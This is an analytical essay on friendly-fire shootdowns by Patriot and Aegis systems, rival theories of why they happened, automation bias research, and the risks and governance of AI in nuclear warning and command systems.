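In October 1962, American leaders had hours to decide against retaliating for the downing of the spy plane, but an air-defense crew may have only a minute to decide whether to fire. Most of what the crew knows about the target comes from the same computer that labeled it hostile. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot missiles destroyed a British bomber and a US Navy fighter, although people could have prevented the launch in all three cases.

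The Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defense system. Each battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and launchers. In semi-automatic mode, a person must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defense against nuclear missiles that the United States briefly operated in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space in the first minutes of a nuclear war, while Patriot covers lower airspace that may be full of friendly aircraft.

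Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for more than 35 years, says the Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode. But during the 1991 war with Iraq, crews used it against Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage every step, and the Army became very confident in it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that official guidance had made automatic mode the default by 2002.

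### The Tornado, March 2003

The British aircraft was a Tornado GR4 returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, puts the shootdown at 23:48 on 22 March, or 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so either date is correct. Scharre's date of 24 March is wrong.

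The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The crew then used identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio query to which a friendly aircraft replies automatically, but received no reply. The battery was in semi-automatic mode, so it fired only after a person approved the shot. The missile killed both men aboard the Tornado.

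The inquiry found a long list of contributory factors:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and fitted to what Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the crew did not know. There is no firm evidence that it answered a single query during the whole mission.
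- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The people who planned the Tornado's route home had not allowed for where the Patriots were.

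The three safeguards that failed in the accident, the automated classification, the IFF and the human operator, depended on one another, although Scharre describes them as independent. The computer used a missing IFF reply as one criterion for classifying an object as a missile, and the crew relied on that classification. The inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The British also had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a pilot could follow it only if he knew about the failure, and some power faults triggered no warning in the cockpit. One electrical fault could therefore disable the IFF, cause a misclassification and leave the backup procedure unused, which makes the accident much closer to a common-mode failure than to three unrelated failures.

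The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, so its figure is probably more accurate, though the two may measure different parts of the engagement. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting might have killed the crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

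US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until somebody returned it to "ready".

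Ten days later the system reported a ballistic missile over central Iraq. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile. The Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was nearby in a Navy F/A-18, flying back to an aircraft carrier. Hawley thinks the missile switched on its own seeker as it approached the false target and found the jet instead.

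The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes a somewhat different account from Central Command. In this version, a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and told headquarters, which agreed. A second battery then detected the same supposed missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The three groups became "increasingly confident" because they confirmed one another's conclusions, and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles.

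The accounts disagree on whether anybody meant to fire. This may be partly a difference in wording, since an order to bring launchers to ready worked as an order to fire. They also disagree on whether the crews misidentified a jet or saw something that was not there. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) offers an explanation that could reconcile these two versions. It cites work by the physicist Theodore Postol suggesting that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile track. Postol called this an informed guess. If he is right, a real aircraft helped create the "ghost", though there was no missile. This would also explain why neighboring batteries agreed, since their reports would have had a common cause.

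The standby rule illustrates Perrow's warning about added safety devices. It was meant to give people one more decision before a launch, but under it the word "ready" had a meaning that the director did not intend.

Ding thinks the ghost track would have been hard to discover during development. But Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, reported hundreds of false missile tracks and said problems with the Patriots were evident in Kuwait weeks before the invasion. People in the field may therefore have known about false tracks in general, even if nobody had foreseen that one would combine with the new standby rule. Pilots knew that Patriots were dangerous. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, had listed avoiding them among his main concerns.

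### Two of eleven, or three of twelve?

Patriots successfully engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war. Hawley and Scharre add the two friendly aircraft to get 11 engagements, 18 percent of them mistakes. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. The extra incident happened a few days into the war, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the F-16's pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. The U.S. Army (2004) and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, both list this as a third incident. But the Patriot did not fire, so two in 11 better measures how often its shots were wrong.

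Neither fraction shows how often the system mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so the Patriots shot down roughly one in 20,000. The Board pointed out that about 60 batteries were watching these flights, which gave the system millions of chances to make a mistake.

The high share of wrong shots came largely from how few real targets there were. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognizes every enemy missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 5,000 for one. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about eight false alarms. With only nine real missiles, nearly half of all alarms would be false. In a war with 900 enemy missiles, the same eight would be less than 1 percent of alarms, and a crew that trusted every one would nearly always be right. The Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training to trust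 it, suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for Iraq. (The only supposed anti-radiation missile that American Patriots engaged in the war was the Tornado.)

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, a normal passenger flight, appeared on its radar. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward the ship, although it was climbing. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

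The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, then one of the most advanced combat systems in the world. Investigators found that Aegis had recorded the airliner's altitude correctly, but several crew members mistakenly reported that the aircraft was descending.

One explanation is a confusion of track numbers, the labels a radar system gives objects so operators can refer to them. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, which Ding reports as a possibility, the *Vincennes* had labeled the airliner 4474 and a nearby American ship, the USS *Sides*, had labeled it 4131. In this account, Aegis merged the two records under 4131, then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When someone on the *Vincennes* asked for the latest on 4474, the answer accurately described the Navy aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner.

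The other, simpler explanation is that someone may have misread a falling number, perhaps the distance to the aircraft, as a falling altitude. Aegis showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. To find that out, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad, under the pressure of battle. Both explanations could be true.

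Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, the company that built Aegis, had asked for the missing display more than a decade earlier. He had used similar systems on ships during the Vietnam War. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about the display. RCA's managers had real objections, including a crowded screen and a radar beam too broad to measure well the changes it would show. They also said that the Navy had never asked for it. Jaffe answered that the Navy officers they dealt with had never operated such a system themselves.

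The official investigation emphasized stress and scenario fulfillment, in which people who expect an attack interpret the evidence to fit that expectation. The crew had reason to expect one because they were already in a gunfight, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. Later researchers thought that too much information and awkward displays explained the errors better. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page official report and none to RCA.

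CSET contrasts the Army, whose doctrine favored the machine's judgment, with the Navy, which had several sailors identify each aircraft and warned them that the equipment could fail. The *Vincennes* still shot down Flight 655. Involving more people in a decision helps only if they have the right information, and those on the ship may all have heard the same wrong report.

### Ding's explanation: decisions made years earlier

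Ding criticizes normal accident theory and high reliability theory for focusing mainly on what happens once a military is using a system. By then, he argues, designers and procurement officials have made most of the decisions that affect its safety. He calls his alternative "software development lifecycle theory."

Ding mainly criticizes the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which officials write the requirements and a contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system, in that order. Operators can comment only near the end, when big changes cost too much. Ding thinks this leads to accidents in three ways: displays are confusing, developers miss hazards that an experienced operator would have spotted, and known hazards stay in place because fixing them would mean starting again. The alternative is to build software in short cycles and let operators try each version.

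His clearest example is from February 1991, when a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software's timing became less accurate the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they did not prioritize it because they assumed nobody would leave the system running that long. The failure did not come from an unexpected interaction, and better drills would not have helped soldiers who did not know they needed to restart the computer. Somebody who had spent a week with a Patriot crew might have noticed how long they left the system running.

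Ding then applied the three theories to the *Vincennes*, the 2003 shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. He looked for evidence that only one theory would predict. Normal accident theory predicts new and unexpected interactions, high reliability theory predicts mistakes by badly prepared operators, and his own predicts familiar problems that nobody fixed because of how the military bought the system.

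| What went wrong | Did anyone know beforehand? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Ghost missile track (F/A-18)** | False tracks perhaps, this sequence no | Normal accident theory |
| **"Ready" order that fired a missile (F/A-18)** | The director did not realize | Normal accident theory, training |
| **Patriots mistaking aircraft for missiles** | Yes, from operational tests | Ding's theory |
| **Unreliable IFF** | Yes, from exercises | Ding's theory, in part |
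| **Crews drilled to trust the system** | Yes, Hawley had warned of it | High reliability theory |
| **Missing codes and radios (Tornado)** | Not clear | None of them especially |
| **Reassigned track number (*Vincennes*)** | Disputed | Normal accident theory or Ding's |
| **No altitude trend (*Vincennes*)** | Yes, an engineer had complained | Ding's theory |

The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory best. A false track, a well-meant standby rule, an ambiguous order and a jet in the wrong place combined in a way that nobody had planned for. The Tornado shootdown fits much less well. Earlier tests had already shown that Patriots could confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fully corrected the problem nor taught operators about it. The Defense Science Board had also seen IFF perform badly in many exercises and said it "remains puzzled" that nobody had pushed through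 a proper fix.

The IFF problem supports Ding's argument less than he thinks. People knew about a fault and left it alone, which counts against surprise as the explanation but does not show that the waterfall method was to blame. Sagan's account of rival interests inside a military would predict the same neglect. The Tornado's own fault was probably in its power supply, not its software, and consulting operators in the 1980s would not have delivered the battery's communications equipment in time.

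High reliability theory also explains part of the record. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills officers needed to track other aircraft. The Army's own board of inquiry complained of "rote drills" and thought the crews' training inadequate for such a lethal weapon. Ding replies that the misleading IFF result would have left even an expert with no obvious reason to overrule the computer. This seems right about the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew also lacked a link to headquarters. It is less convincing about the F/A-18, since a director who knew what "ready" did in automatic mode would not have given that order.

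The *McCain* collision counts against an idea common in high reliability theory, that experienced people should feel free to work around a bad procedure. The ship's captain found some of the steering system's automatic functions confusing and routinely ran it in backup mode. This removed built-in safeguards and let crew members at different stations take over the steering, which contributed to the confusion before the collision.

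Hawley supports parts of all three theories. He blames the acquisition process and says Army units fell short of being high reliability organizations, but he also calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense. Yet he had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, and an investigator told him after the war that the paper had predicted everything. Like the engineer's memo before Three Mile Island, the paper predicted the kind of accident but not the particular chain of events. How much this weakens normal accident theory depends on how specific a warning must be for an accident to count as anticipated.

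In 2006 the Army tested new software that it had written partly to correct what went wrong in Iraq. Hawley, who took part, reports that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns like those of 2003 still happened far too often.

### How strong is Ding's test?

Ding deliberately chose accidents that others had used to illustrate the rival theories, which is a fair way to make the test harder. Scharre, for example, had presented the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents. If Ding's theory explains them, that is stronger support than explaining a case chosen to suit it. Ding also interviewed engineers and used a government report on the poor quality of Aegis testing. The report drew on interviews from before the *Vincennes* accident, which reduces the risk of hindsight bias.

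But three of the four cases are accidents, and all four are American. The waterfall method was the normal way for the Pentagon to buy software, so nearly any accident would involve it, whatever the cause. If 95 percent of military systems came from that method and it had no effect on safety, three accidents picked at random would still all involve waterfall software about 86 percent of the time. Showing that the method raises the risk would require comparing accident rates in systems built with and without it. Ding's tracing of particular defects, such as the missing altitude display, is better evidence than the fact that all three accidents involved the waterfall method.

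The fourth case is meant to serve as the comparison. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, the service's in-house software unit, which builds programs in short cycles with their users. The planning tool began to fail as the number of flights grew far beyond its capacity. Engineers fixed it within 12 hours with advice from operations center staff, and the airlift moved more than 120,000 people.

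The Kabul case is weak support for a theory of accidents. Ding points out that it was one mission and that a software failure would have had milder consequences, such as a plane taking off without a refueling tanker and having to land somewhere else. He also doubts that constant updating would suit nuclear command and control. The case does show that programmers who know their users can repair software quickly, but the Kabul team had 12 hours, far longer than the minute or so available to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

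Ding's theory is most persuasive as an explanation of where some of the hazards came from. It need not replace Perrow's, as Ding says, because a bad acquisition process can leave a military with a complex, tightly coupled system.

### Automation bias in an experiment

Many accounts attribute the Patriot shootdowns to **automation bias**, the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It is hard to judge how much checking is adequate, because relying on a good machine is sensible and a single wrong decision is not enough to establish whether an operator trusted it too much. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a hostile label for the aircraft, no IFF reply and no link to headquarters, so a more skeptical crew might also have fired.

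Experiments can separate these things because researchers control the advice and know the right answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft with the help of a decision aid. They varied whether they described the aid as a person or an AI system and how competent they said it was, and measured how its advice affected participants' answers.

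The researchers expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to fall somewhere in between. This is roughly what they found. People with the least experience were slightly averse to the AI's advice, while over-reliance appeared at low levels of knowledge and leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and how competent the researchers had said the aid was.

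A group's average trust in a machine can therefore be misleading. If half the group trusts the machine too much and the other half too little, the group as a whole may look balanced.

The finding about knowledge is weaker evidence of cause and effect than its sample size suggests. The researchers did not control how much people knew about AI, and those who know a lot may also differ in age, education or confidence. The results for the descriptions of the aid are stronger evidence, because the researchers chose the descriptions. These results bear directly on the Army's practice of telling Patriot crews that the system was reliable, since telling people that an adviser is competent can change how much they rely on it.

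Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary adults are a reasonable stand-in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft. That is plausible for the task itself, but survey respondents don't fear that a missile is about to kill them. The researchers also did not set out to test time pressure, because they considered its effect well established. The study therefore supports the general idea that a little familiarity can be dangerous, but it doesn't show how often a Patriot crew with one minute to decide would accept a wrong label.

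### What approving each shot can achieve

Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley to study the shootdowns, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never requires them to act. Hawley concluded that any automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

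Frequent requests for approval can cause the same problem. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine that often stopped with obscure error messages. Because the warnings were usually meaningless, operators learned to press a key to continue. They did so dozens or even hundreds of times a day, including when the machine was giving patients overdoses. Patriot crews, by contrast, learned to say yes because the system was supposed to be right.

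Even an attentive operator has to accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other. In the invented Patriot example, with eight false alarms in the war, suppose an operator rejects 80 percent of false alarms but also 2 percent of real ones. With nine enemy missiles, the operator would prevent about six wrong shots but have about a one-in-six chance of letting at least one missile through. With 900 enemy missiles, the same operator would still prevent about six wrong shots but would let 18 missiles through. The Army could therefore have been right to train crews to trust the system in a massive attack, but wrong to send them to Iraq with the same habits.

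The operator in this example can tell most false alarms from real ones, but doing so requires information that the computer has not already used. Asking the Patriot crew to press one more button before firing on the Tornado would have added no information. A working link to headquarters might have helped, because someone there could have known that two Tornados were returning. Permission to wait might also have helped, because the aircraft's path was about to change.

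The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, along with new displays, software and training to make this possible. Hawley supports better training but is more pessimistic. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he still sees a need for automatic fire when many missiles arrive at once.

Scharre gives another reason for keeping people involved. People failed to prevent two shootdowns, but they could stop the Patriots afterwards, whereas a fully autonomous system might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft. The events of 2003 partly support his argument. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defense, and no Patriot fired again during the war. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the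 restriction also left troops with much less protection. As Hawley says, it was lucky that there were no more missiles to shoot down.

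## AI in nuclear warning and command

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and knew little about the target beyond what their computer showed. Officers who assess warnings of nuclear attack depend on machines in much the same way, and their mistakes could do far more harm. **Nuclear command and control** means the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. AI could make this system more or less reliable, depending largely on where in the system governments use it, and they have disclosed very little about where they do.

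### The public record in 2026

Most official statements come from the United States. Admiral Richard Correll heads US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the successor to SAC. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he predicts a "profound, possibly existential advantage" for the first country to make full and responsible use of AI in military work, from sensors and supply to command. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that he also told a symposium that the Pentagon was modernizing nuclear command, control and communications and integrating AI and autonomous systems. He listed these as parallel efforts, which doesn't establish that the AI is going into the nuclear system. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, spoke in 2024 of AI giving commanders an advantage in making decisions but wanted "a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence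 in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025).

Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2022 Pentagon strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces in a network that relies on AI to organize and analyze incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to connect nuclear command, control and communications to this network. The strategy does not prove that anyone has carried out this plan.

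*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) lists existing and planned automation in American warning systems. Warning radars already detect and track possible missiles semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. None of these examples confirms that AI now judges whether a warning of nuclear attack is genuine.

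In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argued that AI was already supporting intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the organizations that run nuclear forces. The argument relies more on the use of such tools in conventional wars, in Ukraine and Iran, than on anything nuclear operators have disclosed. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, thought that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The one nuclear use they mentioned was protecting command networks from cyberattack.

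These two judgments are compatible. A program the Pentagon bought to sort satellite images for a conventional campaign could shape what a president hears in a nuclear crisis, even if nobody classified it as nuclear software.

### What seven governments have promised

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements. Some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the information that leads to it.

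| | What the government has said | Does it cover the information too? |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
| **United Kingdom** | Human political control at all times, whatever AI its systems use (2022) | Yes, in a joint paper with the US and France |
| **France** | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022) | Yes |
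| **Pakistan** | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Yes, by endorsing a 2024 summit document |
| **China** | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Not explicitly |
| **India** | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control (2026) | Not explicitly |
| **Russia** | Human judgment plays a decisive role in the nuclear field (2026) | Not explicitly |

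AI could take over the verification of warnings without breaking even the broader promises. Suppose that one program screens the radar data, another writes the summary, and a third drafts the options. If an officer reads the summary aloud and the president chooses an option, a government could claim that there was a human in the loop throughout. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* explains that the phrase historically meant that people verified and analyzed the warning systems' output and dealt with technical problems, as well as making the launch decision.

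The US Congress used narrower language than the White House. A clause in its 2025 defense act protects the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions but does not mention informing those decisions.

Russia is the hardest case to classify. In *Delegating Destruction*, published in January, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) wrote that Russia had made no such pledge. Russia's report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has since come closer to one, but its phrase "decisive role" is vague. Russia has also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, correctly noting that international law does not define them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what such terms mean or where individual states stand.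 As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

The pledges are also only statements, which a government under pressure could drop. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them and suggest that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

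### Which false alarms could AI prevent?

One argument for using AI in nuclear warning is that satellites and radars collect more data than analysts can examine in the few minutes a missile attack would allow. Agahi describes three ways software could help. It could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, as Northrop Grumman's program was meant to do. It could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also look for odd patterns in the readings that point to a broken sensor instead of an attack. If the software did this quickly and well, leaders would have more time to think.

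The Cold War false alarms give a rough idea of how much AI might help with nuclear warning. Software that compared infrared signatures might have recognized the sunlit clouds that triggered the Soviet satellite alarm in 1983. An ordinary error check, without AI, would have caught the faulty chip that caused the 1980 alarm. The 1979 alarm, caused by a training tape, is more worrying. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train warning software partly on simulated ones. A program trained on simulations might have classified the tape as a real attack with especially high confidence.

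Agahi points out that after a system recognizes a missile, somebody still has to decide whether the launch is a threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack. Agahi also cites, as a warning from conventional war, the 28 February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people during a campaign in which the US military used AI to identify possible targets. This doesn't establish that AI selected the school, but it does show why speed is a poor substitute for checking the intelligence behind a strike.

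Using AI to process more data may not reduce the amount of information leaders have to consider. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect current AI to overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis and to speed up escalation. AI could reduce what an officer has to read by discarding false tracks, or add to it by writing a new assessment every thirty seconds.

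### Two channels and one program

American procedures rely on independent sensors to confirm a warning. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and radars later detect the missile in flight. Because the two work so differently, few natural events would cause a false alarm in both, so a warning is more credible when they agree.

Suppose each channel raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the two fail independently. They will both raise false alarms on the same day once in 1,000 × 1,000 days, or about once in 2,700 years.

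If both channels use the same software to classify what they detect, a flaw in it could affect both at once. Suppose such a flaw causes 5 percent of each channel's false alarms. Each channel raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, so the flaw will cause false alarms in both on one day in 20,000, or about once in 55 years. This makes false agreement about 50 times more frequent than before. Neither channel raises more false alarms than before, so engineers who tested each one separately would not notice any change.

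Presumably nobody would install the software unless it made the channels better, so suppose it also cuts each channel's false alarms by 90 percent.

| | False alarms in each channel | Share from common software | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate channels** | 1 day in 1,000 | None | Once in about 2,700 years |
| **Shared software** | 1 day in 1,000 | 5% | Once in about 55 years |
| **Better shared software** | 1 day in 10,000 | 5% | Once in about 550 years |

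With the better software, operators would see a tenth as many false alarms, but the two channels would falsely agree five times as often as they did when they were separate. With this tenfold improvement, the pair would produce fewer false agreements than the separate channels did only if the shared flaw caused less than about 1 percent of the remaining false alarms. Operators would also have learned from daily experience to trust the system, so they would be less suspicious of a false agreement than before.

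Counting false alarms that fall on the same day overstates the risk from independent channels, because two false alarms would have to arrive within minutes of each other to look like one attack. If they have to fall in the same ten-minute period, independent channels produce false alarms together about once in 390,000 years. The shared flaw triggers both channels at the same moment, so it still produces a joint false alarm once in 55 years.

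The satellite and radar channels could become linked even if each uses different software. A program that combines their data may accept a weaker radar signal after a satellite alert. This is sensible because a faint radar track is more likely to be a missile if a satellite has just detected a launch. But the radar then no longer provides independent confirmation, and an officer who sees two alerts may not know that one depends on the other. Two companies could also train separate programs on the same simulated attacks and give both the same blind spot.

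All the rates in the example are invented, and a false agreement would still be far from causing a launch, since people would confer and look for other evidence. But the calculation shows that a buyer of such software would need to ask how often the channels are wrong together, which the usual measure, each channel's own error rate, leaves out. The joint error rate is very hard to measure, because in a good system it might take decades to observe a single case.

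### Leveson's case for keeping AI out

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who criticized Perrow's grid, argued that nuclear systems should not contain AI at all. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she also argued that the false alarms of the previous 50 years never led to disaster mostly because engineers had designed the systems very conservatively.

Her best example is the bomb itself. Designers prevented accidental detonation through isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Roughly, they put barriers between the detonators and any source of energy, made the arming signal unlike anything an accident would produce, and chose essential parts that would stop working in a fire or crash before the barriers failed. They used simple mechanical devices and avoided software. When software was necessary, as on the space shuttle, NASA wrote detailed requirements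 before any code and tested exhaustively. (Leveson therefore rejects the short development cycles that Ding recommends, at least for safety-critical systems.)

Leveson argues that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. Engineers have traditionally analyzed each component separately and combined the results, as the calculation above does for independent channels. This works only if the components behave the same way together as they do alone, without feedback or hidden connections. She also doubts that probabilities make sense for software, since a program doesn't wear out at random as a valve does. If she is right, nobody could work out the 5 percent in the example beforehand.

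Two of her cases show how working parts can combine badly. In a planned test during a ferry flight, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently unknown to everyone involved, the software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed instructions, and no part of the aircraft had failed.

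In the other case, from 2005, analysts applied Leveson's method for finding hazards to the American missile defense system shortly before its deployment. Analysts using this method start with a dangerous command, such as enabling a launcher when there is no threat, and work out what could lead to it, rather than looking for parts that might fail. The published account uses a fictional version of the system, in which operators run periodic tests with simulated interceptors. The analysts found that for a brief interval after someone connected live interceptors, a test command could still reach the launcher. They also found that the commands to enable and disable firing traveled by different routes, so a delayed "enable" could arrive after the "disable" that was supposed to cancel it. They found these faults on paper, which suggests that some normal accidents can be predicted.

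Ordinary software caused all these problems, so they are reasons to avoid complexity more than AI in particular. Leveson argued that AI makes the problems worse because people cannot establish that it is trustworthy, even with her newer methods. She concluded that nuclear command should exclude AI and use as little software as possible.

Leveson's historical claim is strongest for the devices inside the weapon. Warning systems already contained plenty of software by 1979, and their record is much less reassuring. It is also hard to tell how much of the good outcome was due to conservative design rather than luck. Leveson grants that avoiding software in critical functions will no longer be possible, which weakens the claim that the old approach can continue. And if AI could have prevented some false alarms, a ban would give up that benefit.

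The two sides disagree most about AI in the live chain, where an officer has to act on its output within minutes. Leveson's objection has much less force against a program that searches the communications software for security flaws during routine work. Engineers can check each flaw it reports before they change anything, and the warning system keeps running if the program fails. Sensor-fault detection is easy to accept if the program only recommends maintenance each morning, but much harder to accept if it can switch off a radar it judges faulty during an attack. The case for AI-assisted warning is therefore good for some supporting jobs and much weaker for combining the warning channels.

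### Would an automated threat work?

A government might also automate launch because doing so removes human control. The Soviet Union came close with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had activated it, radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If the system detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. A person still had to act, so it was only partly automatic. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, and some American writers have argued that the United States needs something similar.

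*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) asked whether automation could also help an aggressor. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that an aggressor could gain the same advantage by handing the launch decision to a computer.

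They tested this on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of Parliament (MPs). In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. All participants first read a vague version of the warning. The public then read one of two explicit nuclear threats, while the MPs read both in random order. One threat kept humans in control, while the other said Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO attack. In the automated case, British and American intelligence confirmed that the system was switched on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning, and said whether Britain should defy it.

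The table shows what changed when the explicit threat was automated.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| **Thought nuclear use more likely** | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| **Less willing to cross the line** | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| **Expected more accidental launches** | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

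The 2023 version included an explicit statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed it from the later versions because it might have exaggerated the contrast.

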